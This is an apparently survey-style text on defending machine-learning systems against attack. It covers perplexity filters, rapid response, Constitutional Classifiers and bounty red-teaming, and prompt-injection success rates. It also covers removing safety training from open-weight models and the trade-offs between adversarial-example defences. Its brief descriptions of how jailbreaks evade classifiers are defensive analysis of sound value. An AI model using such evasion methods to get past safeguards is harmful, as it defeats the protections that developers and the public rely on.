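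A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave each token after reading the earlier ones. If every token had a one-in-twenty chance, the perplexity is 20. Some automated attacks add a string of meaningless tokens to a prompt. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens have a one-in-twenty chance each and 20 meaningless ones have a chance of one in 50,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 96, but for the last 20 tokens alone it is 50,000, so the filter should check short stretches. It is active and attack-agnostic, and useless against a jailbreak in fluent English. It may also flag computer code or a rare language.

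In rapid response, the operator takes a few jailbreaks it has seen in use, has a language model write many variations on them, and retrains a filter on the results. This defence is active and attack-specific, like an antivirus update.

| Defence | Passive or active | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Passive | Harmful requests and known jailbreaks |
| Circuit breakers | Passive | Harmful text, but no jailbreaks |
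| Perplexity filter | Active | Ordinary text |
| Rapid response | Active | A few observed jailbreaks |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Active | Written rules, plus known jailbreak techniques |

### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a pair of filters developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted one includes purifying restricted chemicals. The developer turns the lists into training data:

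1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other steps translate and paraphrase these texts and combine them with known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model reads descriptions of known techniques and invents further attacks.
4. The developer adds ordinary harmless conversations and trains the classifiers on the mixture.

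The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the model replies. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, it stops the reply, though the user may already have seen the beginning.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most questions in a field. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, a figure that relies on their own reports. None of their 113 submissions answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Many of the best submissions exploited the automated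 grading, which gave credit for long answers full of loosely related detail.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. A more lenient version, which needed less computation, was trained on chemical-weapons rules and tested on automated attacks that its training had not included. The classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations sampled, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. The best evidence of robustness and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems.

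Sharma and colleagues argue that even an imperfect filter can hinder an attacker whose project has many steps. In their simple model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a ten-step project, the chance of getting one at every step would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the calculation treats the steps as independent, and a real attacker can retry a failed question or look up some of the answers elsewhere.

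### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by attacking the earlier design. Some attacks scattered a request through harmless material, where the input classifier missed it. Others produced coded replies that looked innocent to an output classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Such disguises can also make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between those two lower scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

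The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It needed 50% more computation than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a first stage that uses little computation, checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. A false alarm in the first stage adds some computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal.

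In the final system the first stage is a linear probe. It takes the activations ψ that the guarded model has already computed and calculates a score

z = W · ψ + b

with learned weights W and a learned constant b. For one openly available model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word can't stop a reply. If the score is high, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Because the probe uses internal activations, it also falls outside the limits that Ball and colleagues proved for external filters.

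The table compares four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Computing cost relative to the older pair | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
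| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing. If the older pair added about a quarter to the computation needed to run a model, as it did in 2025, the new system adds roughly 1%. The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in the background. At that rate, it would refuse about 5,000 of every ten million exchanges.

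The evidence for the final system's extra robustness is weaker. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no universal one. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks. If each attempt had the same small chance of success, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one serious jailbreak or none.

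Test results also depend on who does the testing. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. If a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, that is therefore weak evidence that the defence can stop the most capable attackers.

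### Specific about content, less so about attacks

These classifiers learn a category of harm, so in principle they can recognise a nerve-agent recipe in any disguise. However, they do not flag a request for ransomware until someone writes rules about ransomware. They are meant to be attack-agnostic but are only partly so, because their training data includes known jailbreak techniques and the coded replies of 2026 got past the first version.

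Writing the permitted list takes as much care as writing the restricted one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an input classifier with downloadable weights, follows the same approach, and its rules protect legitimate uses such as journalism, victim support and defensive security analysis. But the same text can be legitimate from one person and criminal from another. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited ones such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Penetration testing, where a company hires someone to break into its own systems, falls in between, under "high-risk dual use". A classifier can't verify who sent a prompt, so it has to refuse some honest professionals or help some criminals.

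Content rules are also poorly suited to stopping prompt injection. An instruction such as "Forward this invoice to the following address" is harmful only because it comes from someone other than the user. The model card for Grok 4.20 by xAI (2026) suggests that a model can resist jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. Users' jailbreaks succeeded in 1% to 2% of tests, while prompt injections succeeded in 33% of tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents.

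### What happens when attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested adaptive attacks against twelve published defences for language models, including trained models, special prompts and filters. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Combining defences helps, but attacks often still succeed. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that several layers of defence cut the success rate of prompt injection from 90% to between 15% and 25%. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, an attacker would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Maloyan also tested models that grade other models' work. An adaptive attack fooled one small grader 73.8% of the time and a majority vote of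 seven different models 19.3% of the time.

For agents that use outside tools, Maloyan limited the damage an injection can do. One measure allows only tool calls on a list fixed for the session, and another runs the agent's code in an isolated environment. Together with further measures of this kind, they reduced the average success rate of injections from 53.7% to 12.4% over 847 test scenarios. The two restrictions are passive because they apply to every action.

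### What the large developers deploy

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When a safeguard triggered in Fable 5, the June 2026 version, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and that some of those requests were harmless.

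Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models because it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic suspended access for all users and trained a classifier against the researchers' technique, an example of rapid response. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks that specific technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often.

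Anthropic called the bypass minor because every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a small bypass reaches only those. The same month, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and SecurityWeek quoted Anthropic's reply that the posts did not show a jailbreak. Both could defend their position because there was no agreed definition of a jailbreak.

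Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. It considers how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero. This makes sense for judging danger, but the same filter failure can be rated critical one year and zero a few years later, once other tools offer the same capability. Measuring whether filters are improving therefore also requires the raw success rate of jailbreaks.

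The safety margin also affects harmless work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that made switches to the weaker model on biology questions about 85% less frequent, which gives an idea of how many harmless questions the original had caught. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of that version, he adds, worked on the weaker model that takes over, so an operator has to harden that model as well.

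In its September system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. But Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, so the protection from training can weaken while the filters around the model get stricter.

OpenAI also combines trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis of misuse, and is more cautious with accounts it considers risky. It put extra work into the model itself for GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports fewer needless refusals, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from refusing everything. Google describes a similar combination of safety training and filters outside the model, and gives the model extra instructions under certain conditions.

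### Why open weights lose most active layers

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over where the model runs. Someone who downloads it can leave out the input and output classifiers and delete any probe the developer built in. As with a released image classifier, the developer can't watch queries or ban accounts. Rapid response fails too, because nobody has to install the update.

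The passive defences stay in the weights when a model is copied, but attackers may be able to remove them. Hong and colleagues list attacks that retrain a model to overwrite its safety training, or edit its weights and activations directly. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge.

A company that hosts an open model for its customers can still put a filter such as *HaloGuard 1.0* in front of it, keep logs and ban accounts. That protects the company's service, but a determined attacker can run the same model on their own hardware. Open models also limit what filters on closed models can achieve. Kimi K2.7, from a family of models with downloadable weights, was among those that reproduced the exploit code in the Fable 5 case, so blocking Fable 5 from writing the code would have done little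 to keep it from attackers.

### How much do the layers add?

Sharma and colleagues measured the layers one at a time on a sample of their participants' prompts. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction, but the comparison somewhat understates the effect of safety training. Participants had often reworded questions to get past the safeguards, which probably explains why even the model without safety training gave few harmful answers. OpenAI's newer figures suggest that the model itself can stop many more attacks, since the share of cyber jailbreak requests that GPT models failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%.

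Layers help most when they fail on different attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but 10% if they missed the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

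Suspending accounts after repeated flags should add considerable protection against jailbreaks. Bounty participants needed thousands of attempts for each success, and they could keep trying after the system blocked them. Suspension would stop most such searches early, unless the attacker opens new accounts or develops the jailbreak on another model. The success rates above don't measure this effect. Suspension does almost nothing against prompt injection, because the flagged account belongs to the victim.

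Nearly all the figures for deployed systems come from the companies that built them. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no success rates from those tests. The independent comparison by Hong and colleagues used the same 100 harmful requests throughout, but each attack had to fit into a single message.

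In a more useful test, the same group of skilled attackers would spend several weeks on each company's complete system, using the same questions and the same definition of success. Testers would run it once with account bans on and once with them off, and would count how often each system refused the same harmless requests.

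## How should a developer choose for a given application?

No defence suits every system, but six questions help a developer choose. Their order matters because an early answer can rule out a defence before anyone spends time measuring it.

1. Who attacks, and how much effort will they make? A detector may be enough against people who run a standard tool, but someone who studies the detector will probably get past it.
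2. Can the developer name the change the attacker will make? Adversarial training and certificates protect mainly against the perturbation types that the developer chose for them.
3. Can the attacker query the system, or do they hold its weights? If they hold the weights, watching their queries won't help.
4. May the system decline to answer, or call a person? If it can do neither, a detector's alarm achieves little.
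5. What do a missed attack, a false alarm and an ordinary mistake cost? Without these figures, nobody can tell whether a defence does more good than harm.
6. How much delay and retraining can the system bear? Some defences multiply the computation, and others need fresh attack examples for as long as the system runs.

### How hard will the attacker try?

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most research on adversarial examples concerns images, where real attackers are rare, while security products face attackers all the time. The developers of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, earn nothing if antivirus software stops the program, so they have good reason to keep trying to evade it.

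A strong motive doesn't always lead to a sophisticated attack. In NIST's phishing case, simple changes were presumably enough. ETSI (2021), the European telecommunications standards body, accepts that a defence can be good enough for some uses even if an adaptive attack would break it, because adaptive attacks take effort and are therefore less common. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (Brink, van Stijn and colleagues), a survey from the Dutch research organisation TNO, similarly advises developers to make attacks require enough resources to deter the attacker they expect, since perfect defences are impossible.

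That reasoning depends on adaptation still requiring a lot of effort. *AutoAdvExBench* also tested AI agents on simplified defences, like those a student might get as homework. One agent broke 21% of the real defences and 54% of the simplified ones, while another broke 13% and 75%. The gap suggests much of the difficulty lay in working with untidy research code. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so untidy code probably offers less protection today.

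A developer should assume an adaptive attacker whenever one successful attack is worth more than a few days of a specialist's time. For less attractive targets, it can be reasonable to assume that attackers will be careless, but the developer should recheck that assumption as attack tools improve.

### Is an attack-agnostic defence the safer choice?

Rosenberg and colleagues prefer attack-agnostic defences, which are most attractive to a developer who doesn't know in advance what changes an attacker will make. However, experiments comparing attack-agnostic and attack-specific defences only partly support this preference.

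*SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) compared ten defences for network intrusion detectors on four traffic datasets, using nine attacks at several strengths. On two datasets, the best single defence was a form of adversarial training. On the other two, it was training on data with random noise added, which needs no attack examples. A developer who had ruled out attack-specific defences would have missed the best option on half the datasets. However, the final test used the same nine attacks used to pick the winners, only at different strengths, so the ranking may not hold for a new kind of attack.

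Meng and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-100 images, with attackers who didn't know about the defences. Randomised smoothing, which is attack-agnostic, mislabelled between 57% and 65% of the attacked images, whatever the attack or its strength. Adversarial training with PGD generally made fewer errors than smoothing against weak attacks and more against strong ones. Smoothing was predictable, but it did worse than an undefended model on clean images and against the weakest attacks.

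The choice should depend on what the developer knows. If they can name the change to the input and generate examples of it, an attack-specific defence is often stronger against it. An attack-agnostic defence makes more sense when nobody can describe the next attack, provided the developer tests it on several perturbation types. ETSI warns that if the threat model doesn't match what attackers can do, certified defences can be "just as vulnerable as empirical ones".

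### What do mistakes cost?

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a month, of which 100 are attacks, and each successful attack costs $1,000. Without a defence, all 100 succeed and cost $100,000. The developer is considering two options:

- Hardening stops 70 attacks but lowers clean accuracy by two points, which adds about 20,000 ordinary mistakes at $1 each.
- A detector stops 60 attacks but raises about 10,000 false alarms at $0.50 each.

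The net gain is the damage prevented minus the cost of the new mistakes:

Hardening: 70 × $1,000 − 20,000 × $1 = $50,000

Detector: 60 × $1,000 − 10,000 × $0.50 = $55,000

The detector wins narrowly, but the result changes with the attackers' behaviour.

| Situation | Hardening | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| As described | +$50,000 | +$55,000 |
| Attackers adapt, and the detector stops only 10 | +$50,000 | +$5,000 |
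| Attacks are ten times rarer | −$13,000 | +$1,000 |
| Attacks are rarer and attackers adapt | −$13,000 | −$4,000 |

The second row assumes that the figure of 70 for hardening came from an adaptive test. If it didn't, that figure would fall too. Hardening becomes the better choice as soon as the detector stops fewer than 55 attacks, which would take only a small drop in the detector's performance.

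Both defences are less useful when attacks are rare, because the number of harmless inputs, and of mistakes on them, stays almost the same. Hardening is worthwhile only if there are at least 29 attacks a month, while the detector needs nine. Above 150 attacks a month, hardening is the better choice even if attackers don't adapt. In the last row of the table, the service is better off with neither defence.

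Published results suggest that these invented figures overstate how well the defences perform. If hardening stopped 70 attacks but reduced clean accuracy by 7.6 points, the average gap between CIFAR-10 models of similar design, it would add about 76,000 mistakes and produce a net loss of $6,000. The best detector in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's comparison caught 21.5% of adaptive attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A detector with that performance would produce a net gain of about $16,500.

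The number of attacks is often the hardest figure to obtain. Brink and colleagues note that little is publicly known about which attacks people carry out in practice, and a successful attack may leave no trace. A developer can run the calculation with a low estimate and a high one. If the same defence is better in both cases, the exact number doesn't matter much.

### How much delay and retraining is acceptable?

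With n members, the voting system of Meng and colleagues needs roughly n times the memory of a single classifier. If the members run in parallel, the system takes only as long as its slowest member to answer. A data centre probably has enough memory and processors to run 22 classifiers this way, but a small camera doesn't.

Adversarial training suits a service that retrains its model anyway. Brink and colleagues recommend repeating it periodically with newly discovered attacks. If nobody can replace the model, as in some cheap devices, the developer has to put the defence around it, for example as an input filter. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) states that only defences which modify the model remain possible in that case, but it seems to have swapped the two kinds of defence.

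### What do the official guides add?

ETSI sorts defences by the attack they address and by whether they modify the model. Adversarial training modifies it, while detectors, input cleaning and voting among several models do not. This helps a developer see what they can add to a finished model, but it doesn't separate active defences from passive ones or show which need attack examples. ETSI's 2021 edition lists both adversarial training and randomised smoothing as ways to improve the model, although only adversarial training needs attack examples.

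That edition also lists gradient masking as a form of hardening, while citing the studies that overcame it. It surveys what researchers have tried, so a developer who reads its headings as recommendations could choose a defence that has already been overcome.

Brink and colleagues group defences by six phases in a model's life, from preparing the data to improving the deployed model. They tested none of the defences, and they call feature squeezing promising even though adaptive attacks had defeated versions of it in 2017. Their advice on threat models is more useful. The developer should write a threat model before looking at any defence, and it should also cover the attacker's strategy, meaning whether the attacker only gathers information or tries to disrupt the model. Brink and colleagues admit that choosing remains difficult even when feasible defences exist.

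NIST's 2025 guide comes closest to a shortlist. It names three classes of defence that have held up against adversarial examples: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which means proving mathematically how a model will behave. All three are passive, so the shortlist leaves out active defences such as rejecting an input or banning an account.

A developer can use the ETSI and TNO guides as checklists for options they have overlooked, but neither guide offers a way to weigh missed attacks against false alarms, or lost accuracy on clean inputs against how often attacks occur. ETSI also notes that researchers are still studying how defences against different attacks interfere with one another.

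### Malware detection

Malware authors have a strong motive to evade detection, and they can often buy an antivirus product and test their programs on their own copy. The developer should therefore assume that they adapt to the defence, and can't rely on monitoring their queries. The main limit on how they can change a program is that it still has to work.

Some features of a program are also harder to change than others. Rosenberg and colleagues note that adding text to the end of a file is much easier than adding calls to system functions. A classifier that relies mainly on the features that are hard to change leaves the attacker fewer options, and choosing those features requires no attack examples. The developer also has to check how much of each file the classifier receives. If it accepts only a fixed length, hardening will not help it recognise malicious code in the part that the system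 cuts off.

Sequence squeezing, which Ishai Rosenberg and others proposed in 2019, adapts feature squeezing to sequences such as a program's system calls. It merges similar calls, so that swapping one for another has less effect on the model's output. It needs no attack examples and can protect a model that is already in use. Retraining on adversarial malware needs examples, but antivirus companies constantly collect new malware and send out updates anyway, so this usual drawback of an attack-specific defence is a small problem for them. Retraining is probably the better main defence for such a company. Squeezing could help against variants that appear between updates, if tests show that it doesn't make the model confuse harmless programs with malicious ones.

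The product can also abstain by holding a doubtful file and running it in an isolated environment. A false alarm then causes a short delay. Automatic deletion is much riskier, since one wrong verdict on a popular program could disable it on thousands of computers.

### Road-sign recognition

Query monitoring doesn't protect against a sticker on a road sign. Rosenberg and colleagues list tampering with a car's pedestrian detection as one of the few image attacks with a real adversary. But attacks are probably very rare compared with the number of signs that cars pass, so a defence that noticeably lowers clean accuracy is hard to justify.

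The developer can name many of the likely changes to the input, such as stickers, unusual angles, dirt and glare. Training on these is worthwhile even if nobody attacks, because dirt and glare occur every day. Making the model robust to faint noise is a poor substitute for this training.

The car can compare the camera's reading of a doubtful sign with a map of speed limits and junctions, which the sticker doesn't alter, instead of just rejecting the sign. If the two disagree, the car can follow the more cautious one. Needless braking may cause an accident, so this check needs a very low false positive rate, and the developer has to allow for roadworks and outdated maps.

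### Face verification

Face verification checks whether the person in front of a camera is who they claim to be, for instance to unlock a phone or open a border gate. A detector suits it well because the system can respond to an alarm by asking for a PIN or calling a guard. Suppose a false alarm only makes the user type a PIN, and costs 5 cents instead of the 50 in the calculation above. The detector could then raise 100,000 false alarms for the same $5,000, or about one for every ten users. The developer could therefore set a much more sensitive threshold, though users may not put up with that many interruptions.

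The fallback must be at least as secure as the camera, because an attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose to reach it. A four-digit PIN that the owner uses everywhere would undo much of the benefit.

The operator can also limit the number of failed attempts, as with passwords. This won't stop an attacker who has extracted the model from a phone and prepared an attack at home, so the developer should also train and test the model on known physical disguises, such as printed glasses and masks.

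### Medical imaging

A hospital doesn't normally let strangers submit scans to its diagnostic software. An attacker would need access to the image files, and someone with that access might find it easier to swap two patients' scans or edit the written report than to craft an adversarial example. Insurance fraud is one motive, but ordinary diagnostic errors are probably far more common than attacks.

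Clean accuracy should therefore come first. In the invented calculation, hardening loses money once an ordinary mistake costs more than $3.50, and a wrong diagnosis can cost far more. Ordinary computer security can provide much of the protection instead. If the scanner digitally signs each image, the hospital can detect any later alteration, however faint, with practically no false alarms.

Cleaning the images is also risky because, as Brink and colleagues warn, transforming inputs can destroy useful information. They recommend that developers test for this as well as for effectiveness. A filter that removes an attacker's noise might also remove a small tumour. A detector does less harm if a radiologist reviews the scans it flags, provided the department has time to do so.

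An insurer that accepts scans uploaded by its customers has more reason to adopt a defence, because an attacker controls the uploaded file and could make money by altering it.

### When do layers help?

A second layer is worth having only if it stops attacks that get past the first. Suppose the service in the calculation uses both hardening and the detector. Together they add $25,000 worth of mistakes and false alarms. Hardening stops 70 attacks and lets 30 through. If the detector catches 60% of those 30, it stops another 18:

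88 × $1,000 − $25,000 = $63,000

This is better than either defence alone. But if the detector catches only attacks that the hardened model already resists, the total stays at 70:

70 × $1,000 − $25,000 = $45,000

This is worse than either defence alone. To make up for its false alarms, the detector has to catch more than five of the 30 attacks that beat the hardened model.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* combined three detectors, proposed by Gong, Metzen, Feinman and their colleagues, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. These layers overlapped a great deal. On CIFAR-10, the L2 change an attacker needed rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, which is still too small to see. The table shows how often examples made to fool one detector also fooled another.

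| Made to fool | Also fooled Gong | Also fooled Metzen | Also fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector added very little to the other two because it missed more than 90% of the examples that fooled either of them. A developer who tested each detector separately would not have noticed this overlap.

Defences designed to work together did only slightly better. One used a general digit classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on some of the digits, and treated disagreement as a sign of attack. The attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses* made the general classifier and every relevant specialist output the same wrong digit. It needed an average L2 change of 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier but still small.

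Variety among the members of an ensemble helps against attackers who don't know about the defence. Meng and colleagues built ensembles of 2 to 14 randomly chosen classifiers for CIFAR-100 and repeated the experiment five times. Against one strong attack, the error rate of the worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26% as the ensembles grew. Ensembles that mixed many ways of altering the image also did better in most cases than those that used only rotations or only shifts.

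Meng and colleagues then added a detector, adapted from Feinman's, to their 72-classifier system for handwritten digits. They reported that the combination caught or correctly labelled more than 90% of adversarial examples from an attacker with full knowledge of the classifiers. However, that attacker didn't target the detector. Earlier attacks had beaten Feinman's detector by targeting it, so the combination would probably do worse against an attacker who knew about both the classifiers and the detector.

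Layers are more likely to fail on different inputs if they use different information. Two detectors that examine the same image may well share weaknesses, while a map or an account's history provides evidence that altering the image doesn't affect. A developer can check for shared weaknesses by attacking the whole system at once and counting how many of the attacks that beat one layer also beat the next.

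### Choosing a defence for each input

A system can also pick one defence for each input instead of running several together. Chen and colleagues built a selector that does this for network intrusion detection. They ran adversarial examples through each of ten defences, recorded which one worked best for each example, and trained the selector to predict that defence. The selector takes about one millisecond per input, compared with 23 to 27 milliseconds for trying every defence.

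The table gives average F1 scores over the nine attacks. F1 is a percentage that falls when the system misses malicious traffic or flags harmless traffic. The last column shows the score a perfect selector would have achieved.

| Dataset | No defence | Best single defence | Selector | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 35.8 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 93.4 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 30.2 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 83.3 |
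| X-IIoTID | 18.0 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 95.9 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 70.6 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 |

The selector beat the best single defence on every dataset, by between two and nine points. Chen and colleagues advertise an average improvement of 201%, but that figure is the average of nine percentages from one dataset, WUSTL-IIoT. Almost all of it comes from one attack, DeepFool, against which the selector raised the score from 2.1 to 40.5, an increase of 1,800%. The average score on that dataset rose by less than two points.

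A bad selector can make performance worse. On Edge-IIoTset, picking a defence at random gave an average score of 69.2, slightly lower than using no defence.

Chen and colleagues' selector is attack-specific in the sense used here because it learns from examples of nine attacks, although they call it attack-agnostic. When they left DeepFool out of the training on WUSTL-IIoT, the selector's score against DeepFool fell from 36.2 to 1.0. The average over all nine attacks fell by at most 5.5 points on any dataset, even with three attacks left out. That average is of little use to a developer if the attacker finds out which attacks are missing and uses one of them.

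They did not test an attacker who knows about the selector. Such an attacker has to beat only the defence the selector picks, and might be able to alter the input so that the selector picks a weak one. A majority vote is harder to beat because the attacker has to fool many classifiers with the same input. Until someone runs that test, a selector is best suited to systems whose attackers use standard tools and are unlikely to study the defence.
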